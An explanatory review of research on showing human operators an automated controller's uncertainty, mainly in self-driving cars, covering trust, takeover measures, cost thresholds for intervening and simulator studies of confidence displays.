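# Showing operators how uncertain an automated controller is, and whether it helps them intervene in time

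## What does it mean to show an operator a controller's uncertainty?

An uncertainty display shows the person supervising an automated system how likely that system is to be wrong, or to fail, at that moment. It can be a percentage on a screen, a row of bars, a coloured light or an alarm with several levels. The automated system is the controller, whether engineers designed its rules by hand or trained it on data. The person who supervises it and can override it is the operator. Researchers have tested uncertainty displays in cars, aviation and military tasks because the operator has to step in when the controller reaches its limits, and often cannot tell when that is about to happen.

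### A car in fog

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 70 miles an hour while the person in the driver's seat reads. Somewhere ahead, a vehicle has stopped. Fog comes down and scatters the pulses of the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, so the controller's information about the road gets worse. Nothing changes inside the car, which holds its speed and stays in its lane while the driver keeps reading.

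In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) had 34 people do a visual search task on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself. The automation failed once in the 20-minute drive, in the thickest fog, with a stationary vehicle ahead and another car passing on the right. One group's instrument panel showed the automation's uncertainty as an animated heartbeat that quickened as the fog thickened, and displayed the heart rate as a number. The other group had no uncertainty display and had to notice the fog for themselves.

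Something similar happens on real roads. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which Teslas were running Full Self-Driving software in glare, fog or airborne dust. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software either did not detect that its cameras could no longer see properly or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Unlike the reader in the fog, these drivers had a duty to watch the road throughout, but NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) raises the possibility that they did not know the software was impaired, or did not know that they had to avoid the hazard themselves.

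Engineers call this division of labour supervisory control. A computer runs the process from moment to moment, while a person sets its goals, monitors it, diagnoses faults and intervenes if necessary. Monitoring is the weak point in this arrangement. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the case of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

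Even a sensible operator will miss failures. When a controller rarely fails, checking it rarely reveals a problem, so the operator attends to whatever else needs doing. Psychologists call this shift complacency, and Kunze and colleagues note that earlier experiments found it especially pronounced with highly automated systems that failed only once. If a driver looks up for one second in every ten and the controller fails at a random moment, about four seconds will pass on average before the driver is looking at the road. At motorway speed, the car covers some 120 metres in that time. With a more reliable controller, it is more reasonable to look up less often, but this lengthens the delay when the controller does fail.

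Passengers can easily judge how far to trust a human driver. Kunze's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving* (2019), compares riding with an old friend who drives well to riding with a visibly anxious young stranger. Anyone would relax in the first car and watch the road in the second. An automated car may drive as well as the friend in clear weather and as poorly as the stranger in fog, but nothing in its manner shows the passenger the difference. Drivers cannot simply memorise the conditions it cannot handle, because, as Kunze points out, its developers may not know them all.

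### Confidence, trust and awareness

Controller confidence is the controller's estimate of the probability that its current action or judgement is right. Uncertainty is the remainder, so 80% confidence means an estimated 20% chance of error. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the observed success rate, so that the controller is right in 80% of the cases it marks as 80%.

Calibration alone does not make a display useful. If a car drives 1,000 stretches of road and handles 950 of them without fault, a display that always reads 95% is calibrated, but it doesn't help the driver decide when to stop reading a book and watch the road. A more useful display might read 99% on the 900 clear stretches, of which 891 go well, and 59% on the 100 foggy ones, of which 59 go well. It is also calibrated, and it shows the driver that the car is more likely to make a mistake in fog.

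Many displays in experiments do not show a probability. The heartbeat display in the driving simulator ran from 50 beats a minute, when drivers could see more than a kilometre, to 140, when they could see less than about 90 metres. It tracked poor visibility, a cause of failure, but gave no probability of success that anyone could check against the controller's actual success rate.

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. An operator's trust alone doesn't determine what they do, since a pilot may trust an autopilot and still have no time to engage it. Trust calibration is the match between this attitude and what the controller can do. Operators who trust a controller too much tend to misuse it by leaving it in charge where it cannot cope. When they trust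 it too little, they tend to disuse it, as some paper-mill workers did when they rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Lee and See add two properties. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If a car drives excellently in sunshine and poorly in fog, but the driver's trust falls only from 90% to 85%, resolution is low. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A driver with high functional specificity might trust the lane-keeping but not the detection of stationary vehicles. One with high temporal specificity trusts the car less during a minute of fog and more again when it lifts.

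An uncertainty display mainly affects the resolution of a driver's trust and its specificity over time. A driver whose trust is right on average can still be reading when the controller is uncertain. In the simulator study, drivers' trust ratings rose and fell with visibility only in the group that had the heartbeat display. But a single figure for the whole car does little for functional specificity, because the driver cannot tell from it whether the steering or the obstacle detection is in doubt.

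To take over well, a driver also needs situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. In the fog, a driver first has to see a grey shape, then recognize it as a vehicle stopped in the same lane, then foresee that a swerve to the right would hit the car coming past. A confidence figure provides none of this information and can at best prompt the driver to look up and find it.

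*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance, which is acting when a warning comes, from reliance, which is refraining from action or checking while there is no warning. A driver who looks up from a book when a warning light comes on is complying, and one who keeps reading because the light is off is relying. Both terms describe visible behaviour, and *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* stresses that neither implies that trust is the cause. A driver may ignore a light out of distrust or because they are absorbed in the book. The distinction fits an on-off light better than a continuous display, which always shows a reading. A driver watching seven bars shrink to four sees no clear point at which a warning begins, and has to pick a threshold.

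### Displays, requests and explanations

Designers have shown uncertainty in many ways. The heartbeat display combined a moving symbol with a number. Kunze and colleagues describe two earlier designs for the instrument panel, a schematic face with an uncertain expression and a set of seven bars, one for each level. Other designs use the colour of a light at the edge of vision, or vibration in the seat, so that the driver doesn't have to look directly at a display. Control rooms usually show uncertainty through alarms. A likelihood alarm has more than two stages, each representing a different probability of a real problem.

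People easily confuse an uncertainty display with a takeover request, which is an explicit signal that the operator must take control by a deadline. A display leaves the operator to decide what to do. At 60% confidence, a driver might take the wheel, or just stop reading and watch the road. The simulator study used both. The heartbeat display ran throughout the drive, and the request came seven seconds before the car would have hit the stopped vehicle. The study therefore tested a display added to a request, and provides little evidence of how drivers would manage with a display alone.

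An explanation gives a reason, such as "Fog is scattering the lidar pulses", rather than only a level, such as "confidence 60%". Lee and See make a similar distinction between information about performance (what the automation does and how reliably) and information about process (how it works). An explanation may help an operator judge whether the trouble will pass, but it takes longer to read, so a long one is of little use to a driver with seven seconds left. The categories overlap in practice, since most drivers will take a display that flashes red at its lowest level as an order.

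All three depend on the controller detecting that something is wrong. In a silent failure, the controller does not detect the problem or warn of it, and the display may keep showing high confidence.

### What to measure

Takeover time is the most common measure in driving studies. It is the time from a takeover request or a failure to the operator's first control input, which in the simulator study was the first change in steering, brake or accelerator. Minimum time-to-collision instead measures safety, with higher values being safer. Time-to-collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it, and the minimum is the smallest value during the event.

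A quick takeover can be more dangerous than a slower one. For example, a car might be travelling at 30 metres a second towards a stationary vehicle 210 metres ahead when a takeover request sounds, leaving seven seconds before a collision.

- Driver A touches the brake after one second, still unsure what is happening, and slows by only one metre per second each second for the next three seconds. Then A sees the vehicle and brakes at five metres per second squared. The minimum time-to-collision is 2.9 seconds.
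- Driver B looks first, touches nothing for two seconds, and then brakes at five metres per second squared straight away. The minimum time-to-collision is 4.9 seconds.

Driver A took over in half the time but came much closer to a crash. Takeover time measures how soon a driver moves a hand or foot, and a startled driver can do that before knowing why.

Real data can show a similar split. In Kunze and colleagues' study, drivers with the heartbeat display took over after 2.09 seconds on average and the others after 2.36, a difference that could be due to chance. But their minimum times-to-collision differed significantly, at 2.77 seconds with the display and 1.64 without it. If the researchers had timed only the first input, they would have found no clear benefit from the display.

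Another problem with takeover time is that it is measured from the takeover request. An operator who sees confidence falling may make a pre-emptive takeover, before any failure or request, which leaves no takeover time to record. A display that helps drivers act sooner can therefore appear to slow them down. Suppose that without a display, five of ten drivers respond to the request in two seconds and the other five in four, for an average of three. With a display, the five faster drivers take over before the request, and the five slower ones respond in 3.5 seconds. Every driver has acted sooner, but the measured average has risen from 3 to 3.5 seconds.

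In its questions to Tesla, NHTSA divides the sequence more usefully into the time from an obscurity coming into view to the system detecting it, from detection to the driver being alerted, and from the alert to the system disengaging. A takeover time measured from the alert leaves out the first two intervals, when an uncertainty display could help most.

Whether the operator was right to act depends on what the controller would have done if left alone, not on timing or distance. An intervention is correct if the controller would otherwise have failed, and needless if it would not have. If the controller fails and the operator does not step in, that is a missed failure. In a simulator, the experimenter wrote the script and so knows which interventions were correct. On the road, a driver who takes over in fog and passes through safely will usually never learn whether the car would have done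 so on its own.

A needless intervention gives up the benefit of the automation, even if it looks cautious, and it puts the worse driver in charge when the controller drives better than the person. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* treats intervention as the behavioural opposite of reliance and as a sign of distrust, but allows that an outside event can also prompt it. A display that leads to more takeovers may therefore have made drivers more alert or only more nervous, and counting takeovers is not enough to distinguish the two.

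### Earlier action or ignored noise

Those who favour uncertainty displays expect them to help operators take the right action sooner. The driver in the fog sees the displayed confidence drop, closes the book and looks at the road. By the time the stopped vehicle appears, the driver has already slowed down or taken the wheel, or at least knows about the car on the right when the takeover request sounds. In clear weather, the driver can see from the same display that it is reasonable to keep reading.

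Sceptics expect drivers to start ignoring the display, because fog is common and failure in fog is rare. Suppose confidence falls to 95% on twenty foggy mornings and the car fails on one of them. The display was perfectly calibrated, but the driver looked up for nothing on the other nineteen mornings. People who have had many false warnings tend to respond more slowly or less often to the next one, which is called the cry-wolf effect. However, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment in which participants ignored the cues whether their reliability was high or low. Watching a display also takes effort. Drivers in the heartbeat group particularly disliked having to keep checking it, and Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep doing so over long use, especially in a car that was performing safely. A 20-minute drive with a single failure leaves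 very little time for that kind of fatigue to develop.

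## How could a confidence display change the moment of intervention?

Kunze and colleagues describe a chain of steps between a drop in displayed confidence and the driver taking over. The display shows how well the automation is coping, which brings the driver's trust closer to what the car can do at that moment. A driver who then trusts the car less shifts some attention from a book to the road, gains situation awareness, and is better prepared to take over.

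Kunze and colleagues use Hoff and Bashir's division of trust into dispositional, situational and learned trust. They expect a confidence display to affect only the part of learned trust that changes while a person is using the system, and they treat the rest of that person's trust as settled beforehand. Someone who dislikes all automation may therefore distrust the car at every reading, though more at some readings than at others.

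Even with a confidence display, an intervention can fail at any step. A driver may see the displayed heart rate rise and not believe it, or believe it and carry on with an urgent email. They may look up but be unable to see what is ahead, or understand the danger and still steer badly.

In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a driving-simulator study, drivers with higher trust paid less attention to monitoring, and Kunze and colleagues found the same pattern. Neither result shows that higher trust caused the lower attention, since a driver who watches closely may see the car do something odd and trust it less.

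### Directed and captured attention

Psychologists distinguish attention that a person directs from attention that a signal captures. A driver directs attention when they decide to look up every few seconds because the display shows low confidence, and that decision depends largely on how much they trust the car. A loud beep captures the attention of a driver who did not intend to look, whether or not they trust the car.

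In the first route, a display changes trust, which then changes attention. The heartbeat display used both routes. Drivers could check the heart rate when they chose, and the screen also turned red for half a second whenever the rate rose, so any benefit could have come from either route. To separate them, researchers would have to compare the display with a screen that flashes at the same moments but shows no heart rate.

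Operators tend to pay less attention to a controller that is reliable. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and attributed it to how people divide their attention. It occurs when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one. Kunze and colleagues describe how complacency can reinforce itself. When an operator's trust starts high, it grows as the controller keeps performing faultlessly, so the operator attends to the controller even less. A confidence display could interrupt this process by giving the operator a reason to look before anything has gone wrong.

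Whether the drift is a mistake depends on the penalties for looking and for missing something. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a simulated flight with one automated task. In this model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, yet people with constantly reliable automation monitored it in a way that carried a higher penalty. But even a driver who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures, so Kunze and colleagues want systems to capture attention in critical situations as well.

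### What a glance is worth

Suppose a failure does no harm if the driver sees it within seven seconds. A driver who looks at the road every 20 seconds will see it in time only if it begins in the last seven seconds before a glance, which happens 35% of the time. If a display prompts the driver to look every five seconds, the driver will always see the failure in time.

The example assumes that glances are perfectly regular, that a failure is equally likely to begin at any moment, and that every glance detects it. With less tidy assumptions the advantage shrinks but doesn't disappear:

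- If the driver looks at random moments, at the same average rates, the chances are 30% and 75%.
- If glances are regular but each has only an 80% chance of detecting the failure, they are 28% and 86%.
- If the driver has to see the failure within three seconds, to leave time for braking, they are 15% and 60%.

A display can help a driver notice more failures in time without looking more often overall. Suppose a car drives 900 clear stretches of road with 9 failures and 100 foggy stretches with 41, and every stretch takes the same time. A driver who looks every 20 seconds throughout makes 180 glances an hour and sees 35% of the failures within seven seconds. A driver with a display might look every 40 seconds in clear air and every five in fog. That makes 153 glances an hour, and the driver sees about 85% of the failures within seven seconds, including all of those in fog. In clear air, however,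 the chance of seeing a failure within seven seconds halves to 17.5%.

All this assumes that the driver knows immediately when confidence changes. A driver has to look at a silent dial to notice a change, just as they have to look at the road. If they check the dial every 40 seconds, they will notice a change 20 seconds late on average.

### The threshold for taking over

A driver who has looked up still has to decide whether to take the wheel. Let p be the probability that the controller will fail if the driver leaves it alone. Let C_false be the cost of a needless takeover and C_miss the cost of a missed failure, and assume for now that a correct takeover costs nothing and always works. Taking over has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and leaving the car alone has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Taking over is the cheaper choice when

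p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Suppose a needless takeover does 1 unit of harm and a missed failure does 50. The driver should then take over when the chance of failure is above 1/51, or about 2%. At a displayed confidence of 95%, the expected harm is 0.95 from taking over and 2.5 from leaving the car alone, so the driver should take over. At 99%, the expected harm is 0.99 from taking over and 0.5 from leaving the car alone, so the driver should leave it alone.

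It can therefore be right to act on the less likely possibility. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. By the same reasoning, a driver should take over from a car that has a 97% chance of managing on its own. But someone who acts exactly at the threshold will do so needlessly 50 times out of 51, and with such a low positive predictive value (the share of warnings followed by a real problem), they may learn to stop acting.

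The threshold for taking over depends on the driver's readiness. If a poorly prepared driver can only halve the expected damage, from 50 to 25, the threshold rises from 2% to almost 4%. The threshold for looking up is much lower. If a needless glance does a twentieth as much harm as a needless takeover, and a glance is enough to prevent the failure, looking up is worthwhile whenever p is above about 0.1%. One advantage of a graded display over a takeover request is that it can prompt both actions, a look at 99.5% confidence and a takeover at 97%. But this requires the confidence to be calibrated at the very top of the scale, and engineers need thousands of cases to tell a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%.

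Each handover also carries a penalty, which a driver who took over at every dip below 98% and handed back at every rise would incur repeatedly. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, include a penalty for each handover in their model of a person supervising an AI agent on a long task such as coding. They also found that in records of coding agents, earlier errors helped to predict later ones. A supervisor who has just seen an error therefore has reason to raise their estimate of p, even if the displayed confidence does not change.

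The same arithmetic can be used to judge a display as a whole. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, devised a method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It compares their expected costs, using each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the costs of wrong decisions, the benefits of right ones, and how common failures are. The method works equally well for comparing operators with and without a display.

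Suppose that without a display, drivers miss 30% of failures and take over needlessly on 0.5% of the stretches that would have gone well. With a display, they miss only 10% of failures but take over needlessly on 2% of those stretches. The penalty is again 1 for a needless takeover and 50 for a missed failure. If the car fails on one stretch in 100, the display cuts the average penalty per stretch from 0.155 to 0.070. If it fails on one in 1,000, the display raises the average penalty from 0.020 to 0.025, because the extra needless takeovers outweigh the extra failures that drivers catch. The display makes no difference to the average penalty at about 1.5 failures per 1,000 stretches. A display that helps with a mediocre controller can therefore do more harm than good once engineers have improved the controller.

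An automated monitor may be useful only if it raises very few false alarms. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robot arms with a monitor whose alarm stopped the robot and restarted the task, with no person involved. Even a monitor that detected every failure immediately would be worse than none if it also interrupted more than 2.0 to 3.3% of the runs that would have succeeded. The limit is low partly because missed failures did little harm, since every failed run simply ran out of time. A monitor that prevented collisions could be worth using even with many more false alarms.

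### Waiting for more evidence

Besides taking the wheel or leaving the car alone, drivers can watch the road for another second or two before deciding. Suppose the chance of failure is 10%. With the same penalties as before, the average penalty is 0.9 for taking over immediately and 5 for doing nothing. If two more seconds of watching would show for certain whether the car is going to fail, the driver can wait and take over only if necessary. Waiting then carries a penalty only if the car fails and the driver takes over too late. It is better than taking over immediately if the chance of being too late when the car fails is below 18%.

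Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, worked out the best policy for a decision-maker who watches a stream of noisy evidence and may know only roughly when the deadline will come. The policy balances the penalties for delay, a wrong answer and a missed deadline. They proved that, if missing the deadline is at least half as bad as a wrong answer, the decision-maker should require strong evidence early and accept weaker evidence as time passes, until waiting is no longer worthwhile. Their model treats the two possible wrong answers as equally bad, which they are not for a driver, but the same reasoning applies. A driver with plenty of time can reasonably keep watching at a 10% risk of failure, but as the last chance to act approaches, the risk that justifies a takeover falls towards 2%.

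The last chance to intervene often comes well before the collision. In the earlier example of a stopped vehicle seven seconds ahead, a driver who brakes at five metres per second squared needs 90 of the 210 metres to stop, so must start braking within four seconds. After that, only harder braking or a swerve will help, and a driver who hasn't looked around doesn't know whether the next lane is free. Situation awareness can therefore give the driver longer to act, as well as speed up the response.

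In the robot simulations, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found these deadlines by saving the robot's state at intervals and restarting it many times from each. In one group of 66 failed runs, only 14 contained a saved moment from which the robot had about a 50% or better chance of succeeding if it just carried on. When the researchers also allowed a scripted recovery manoeuvre, the number rose to 34. In other conditions the manoeuvre made success less likely. An alarm that correctly predicts a failure is still useless if it comes after the last moment when the available remedy would have worked.

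Real drivers seem to weigh gains and losses in this way only when they have time. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, asked 315 people to rate what they would gain or lose by various choices, such as following or ignoring a car's suggestion to avoid a collision. The researchers then ran two simulator studies with 54 participants each. When drivers had more than 3.5 seconds to decide, their choices were close to the best ones according to these ratings. With less time, they fell back on simple, cautious choices, such as always swerving or braking, whatever the car suggested. The studies tested suggestions rather than a live confidence display, but they give a rough idea of how early a display must take effect.

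### What experiments should find

If the chain holds, drivers with a display should take over pre-emptively more often, mostly where the car really is likely to fail. Those who wait for the takeover request should be better prepared because they will already have looked at the road. But their reaction time should change little, since a loud request gets drivers' attention whether or not they are prepared. The display in the heartbeat study also clearly improved safety but not reaction time.

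The benefit should therefore show in how drivers steer and brake in the first few seconds. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* that reaction time and looking at the road only weakly predict how well a driver controls the car after a handover. In their model of those seconds, the simulated driver makes errors in judging distance and reduces them by combining successive observations. The model also includes a delay between deciding and moving. A driver who has been watching for a while should therefore judge distances better but may be no quicker to move.

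A confidence display probably has drawbacks too. Drivers have to make an effort to monitor it, and the heartbeat group spent about 12% of the time before the request looking at it. Drivers will probably also get less reading done when confidence is low, and look away from the road for longer when it is high. The display is partly meant to let them look away for longer, but this leaves them more exposed to a silent failure.

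Experiments can also show which step between display and intervention fails. If trust falls but drivers keep reading, the reading task is probably holding their attention. If they look at the display instead of the road, the display's design is at fault. If takeovers increase as much in clear air as in fog, the display has made drivers nervous without helping them tell good conditions from bad.

### The time it takes to read a display

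One objection to a confidence display is that reading it can delay intervention. At 30 metres a second, a driver who glances at the instrument panel for one second travels 30 metres and uses a quarter of the four seconds available before braking. Zhang and colleagues warn that complex information can overwhelm drivers in an urgent takeover. Drivers also have to interpret a percentage. To most people 97% probably seems high, but with costs of 1 and 50 it is low enough to justify taking over. A graded display may even encourage delay, since a driver who sees 90% can wait to see whether it drops to 80%, whereas a takeover request leaves the driver nothing to weigh up.

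I think the objection is right about emergencies and much weaker elsewhere.

A confidence display should help most when confidence falls early, and have no effect or do some harm when it falls at the last moment. Fog, for example, usually thickens over minutes, so a driver can read the display, look up and choose a response well before they have to act. When confidence drops only a second or two before a collision, the driver has no time to read anything, and a plain takeover request is the better signal. Researchers can test this by varying the time between the drop in confidence and the last moment the driver can still act.

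## Do drivers who see the car's uncertainty take over sooner or more safely?

Drivers tend to handle an automated car's failures more safely when they can see how uncertain the car is. It is less clear whether they take over sooner. Most of the evidence comes from simulators, where researchers can make a car fail without hurting anyone.

### A face and seven bars

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a schematic face that looked uncertain when the automation was uncertain. Participants supervised a highly automated car in a simulator while doing other tasks. Only one group saw the face, but both groups experienced a more reliable and a less reliable version of the automation. When the automation failed, drivers who saw the face had a longer time-to-collision. They also had better situation awareness, and they trusted the automation more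 than the other group did, even though they better understood that it could fail.

In the same year, Helldin and colleagues ran a study with 59 drivers in simulated snow. Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, describes their display as a stack of seven boxes that emptied as the automation became less reliable. A red marker beside the second box showed the point below which nobody could guarantee the car's performance. Drivers who saw the boxes took over faster than the control group, although they had spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less.

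Both studies' results on trust may be right, even though they seem to conflict. The face in Beller's study appeared in unclear situations, so drivers could take its absence as a sign that the car was working well. Helldin's drivers were in snow, and the boxes kept showing them that the car was having trouble. A good display should raise trust in a car that is performing well and lower it in one that is not, so average trust over a drive depends partly on the weather the researchers chose.

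### One failure in thick fog

The heartbeat study by Kunze and colleagues, with 17 drivers in each group, gives more detail on how a display might help. Halfway through the drive, the researchers froze the simulation without warning, blanked the screens and asked four questions about the driving situation. The scene matched the later emergency except that it had no stopped vehicle. Drivers with the display answered 46 of 68 questions correctly, and drivers without it answered 33. If all the answers were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But each driver gave four answers, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

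The display also changed where drivers looked. The fog was thickest, and the displayed heart rate highest, in the last 40 seconds before the takeover request. During that time, the display group spent 22 percentage points more of their viewing time on the road, and 22 points less on the tablet, than in the previous 40 seconds, when the air was clear. The control group's attention did not change significantly in the same fog, so people absorbed in a tablet can apparently fail to react even to thick fog.

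When the request came, the display group's minimum time-to-collision was 1.1 seconds longer on average. The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 2.1 seconds, so the true benefit could be tiny or very large. Drivers with the display also swerved less sharply, with peak sideways acceleration averaging 1.64 metres per second squared, against 2.45 in the control group. Peak acceleration along the road, from braking or speeding up, did not differ significantly.

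Drivers who saw the car's uncertainty made their first control input only 0.27 seconds earlier, which was not a significant difference. Even if the difference was real, it probably explains only part of the gain in safety. At 70 miles an hour, a driver who makes exactly the same manoeuvre 0.27 seconds sooner has about eight metres more room. That would account for the extra 1.1 seconds of time-to-collision only if the car had already slowed to about 17 miles an hour, because eight metres adds less time at higher speeds. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from what drivers did after they first touched the controls, which is consistent with their gentler swerves.

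### What the heartbeat display cost

This safety required more attention and effort from drivers. Those who saw the display rated their effort at 5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.7 in the control group. They spent 12% of their viewing time on the display and solved fewer of the visual search tasks on the tablet.

Some of that loss was intended, because the display's designers hoped drivers would stop working on the tasks when the car had difficulty and start again when it didn't. With each step from thicker to thinner fog, the display group solved about 3.6 more tasks a minute, while the control group's rate barely changed.

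But the display group also solved fewer tasks when the displayed heart rate was at its lowest. They had to keep checking whether it had changed, so they lost working time even in clear air, when the display showed that they could safely look away. Kunze and colleagues suggest displays that people can notice in their peripheral vision, and lights or vibration might reduce the time lost.

The heartbeat did not seem to make people nervous. Frustration ratings were almost the same in both groups, at about 3.3 out of 7, and the drivers' own heart rates did not differ significantly. The takeover request raised heart rates by only about one beat a minute on average, so heart rate may not have been sensitive enough to detect mild unease.

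### Faster in snow, but not clearly in fog

Drivers who saw the display took over significantly faster in Helldin's study but not in Kunze's. Kunze and colleagues suggest that the search task kept both of their groups from becoming drowsy, so both reacted equally quickly. Helldin's drivers had less demanding things to do. *Effects of User Interfaces on Take-Over Performance* (Kim, van Egmond and Happee, 2021) reports that they could read or eat sweets, though it gives the sample as 57 rather than 59. If some of Helldin's control group grew sleepy in the snow, the changing display might have kept the other group more alert.

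The displays also differed in how well drivers could tell from them when they would need to take over. Helldin's drivers could watch the boxes empty towards the red marker and get ready. The heart rate display had no such marker, and it had been at its maximum for 40 seconds when the request sounded. Kunze's drivers had good reason to watch the road by then, but they could not tell whether the failure would come in one second or thirty. A display like that can make drivers more aware of the traffic without helping them take over any sooner.

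The studies may not conflict. Kunze's display group was also faster, by about a quarter of a second, but the study was too small to detect a modest difference. With 17 people in each group, the averages must differ by about 0.7 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true difference were half a standard deviation, fewer than a third of such studies would detect it.

Kim and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of how information in the car affects takeovers. Three of these, including Helldin's and Kunze's, tested displays of how well the automation was working. In the third, by White and colleagues (2019), drivers took over significantly faster. But the coloured icons in White's display showed hazards outside the car as well as the state of its sensors. Knowing about the hazards may have been enough to make the 49 drivers react faster, even if they paid no attention to the car's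 limitations.

Kim and colleagues warn that a short takeover time does not prove a takeover safe, but their own selection of studies shows how much researchers have relied on this measure. They included only studies that measured takeover time after a request, and excluded 30 papers for not reporting it. This criterion would also have excluded any study that measured only whether drivers took over before a request.

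### Taking over before the failure

Hopkins compared a continuous display with a takeover request. Her 36 drivers were aged 25 to 30 and had never used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, or automatic lane keeping. Everyone drove both with no display and with one of two aids, in either order. Nineteen drivers got the request, a picture of hands on a steering wheel and a loud beep six seconds before a failure. The other 17 saw Helldin's seven boxes, projected near the bottom of the windscreen. The boxes dropped to level five 26 seconds before a failure, to level four at 20 seconds and to level three at 14. At six seconds they fell below the red marker and turned orange, with the same beep as the request.

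The car failed in two ways. At a junction, it followed the line at the edge of the road into a turning lane instead of driving straight on. Hopkins had taught the drivers about this limitation, so an attentive driver could anticipate it. On a straight road, the car veered to the right for no visible reason.

Far more drivers took over before the failure when they had the boxes:

| Failure | Boxes | Same drivers, no display | Request | Same drivers, no display |
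|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the junction | 94% | 18% | 37% | 5% |
| On the straight road | 82% | 0% | 41% | 0% |

Nearly all drivers who got the request put their hands on the wheel before the failure, 95% at the junction and 100% on the straight road. Most then waited for something to go wrong instead of taking control while the car was still driving normally.

With the boxes, drivers took over about three seconds before the failure on average, compared with a little over half a second with the request. The beep came six seconds before the failure, so the average driver with the boxes still acted after the beep, though some may have acted earlier. Much of the gain may therefore have been a faster response to the final warning. Drivers who had watched the level fall for 20 seconds may have been readier to take the beep seriously.

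Acting earlier did not always bring a matching gain in safety. At the junction, drivers with the boxes steered more smoothly than drivers with the request. On the straight road they took over about two seconds sooner, but both aids reduced the time spent outside the lane by the same 1.6 seconds. The simulator also cancelled the swerve if a driver took over before it began, so those drivers had nothing to correct. Avoiding the swerve is a benefit of acting early, but it does not show that they were better at handling an emergency.

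Hopkins acknowledges that the comparison favored the boxes over the request. The boxes gave drivers longer to prepare, and every fall in the level led to a failure. Drivers who responded to a falling level were therefore always right, so the study could not show how often they would take over needlessly. If a real display fell below the marker ten times for every failure, drivers who took over as often as Hopkins's did would make seven or eight needless takeovers for each necessary one, at least until they learned to respond less often.

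### When drivers wait for the request

A display can also discourage people from acting early. He, Kanaan and Donmez tested 24 novice and 24 experienced drivers in three equal groups (*In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*). One group saw only whether the automation was on. A second group saw up to four green bars across the road ahead, showing how hard the vehicle in front could brake before the automated car would be unable to stop in time. If a situation went beyond that limit, the bars turned red, a brake symbol appeared and three beeps signalled the driver to take over. The bars continuously showed how much the controller could handle, but not its probability of failure.

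Each driver met eight situations in which an observant person could see trouble developing. In one, a slow tractor ahead forced a line of vehicles to brake one after another. The automation could handle half of these situations, and the driver had to intervene in the rest. Drivers with the bars did not intervene early in any of them. They were slower than drivers without the bars to look at the signs of trouble on the road, and spent less time looking at them. Once those signs had appeared, drivers with the bars also spent more time looking at a word game on a screen beside the dashboard.

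The bars still helped when drivers needed to intervene. Drivers who had them kept a longer minimum gap to the vehicle in front than those without them, though the difference was only just significant. The gap was measured in seconds, as the distance between the vehicles divided by the automated car's speed. When the automation could handle the event, drivers with the bars had shorter gaps than the others, possibly just because they left the car to deal with it.

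Differences in timing and instructions probably explain much of the contrast with Hopkins's drivers. Her boxes fell well before the failure, and she told drivers they could take over whenever they thought it necessary. He and colleagues asked drivers to use the automation as much as possible and to take over only when they had to. The takeover request always came when it was needed, so drivers had little reason to look for trouble themselves. Waiting for the request worked in the simulator, but it would be dangerous in a car that can fail without warning.

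A third group saw the same bars and a small diagram of the surrounding traffic, including possible conflicts. The odds that these drivers would act early, or at least prepare to, were almost ten times as high as for drivers who saw only the bars, and 2.6 times as high as for drivers who saw neither. They also kept the longest gaps when they had to intervene. Knowing the controller's limits did not by itself help drivers foresee a conflict, but it was more useful when they also had information about the traffic.

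*With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) reports that in complex urban traffic, sharing the vehicle's situation awareness with drivers led them to switch off the automation less often on their own initiative, and their response to takeovers was no slower. Hopkins's display instead led to more early takeovers, but both changes could be improvements. Drivers in city traffic may interrupt the automation because they do not know the car has already detected a cyclist. A display that prevents such interruptions is useful, but one that also discourages drivers from stepping in before a real failure is not, and counting disengagements cannot distinguish between them.

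### Safety gains are better supported than speed gains

In the studies by Beller, Kunze and He, drivers with an uncertainty display had more time or space when the automation failed or reached its limits, although the displays and safety measures differed. The results for speed are more mixed. Helldin and White found faster takeovers, while Kunze found a small difference that could be due to chance. Hopkins found a large difference with a display whose reading started to fall 20 seconds before the takeover request would have come. In the 2026 study, the shared information did not delay drivers, but this does not show that it made them faster.

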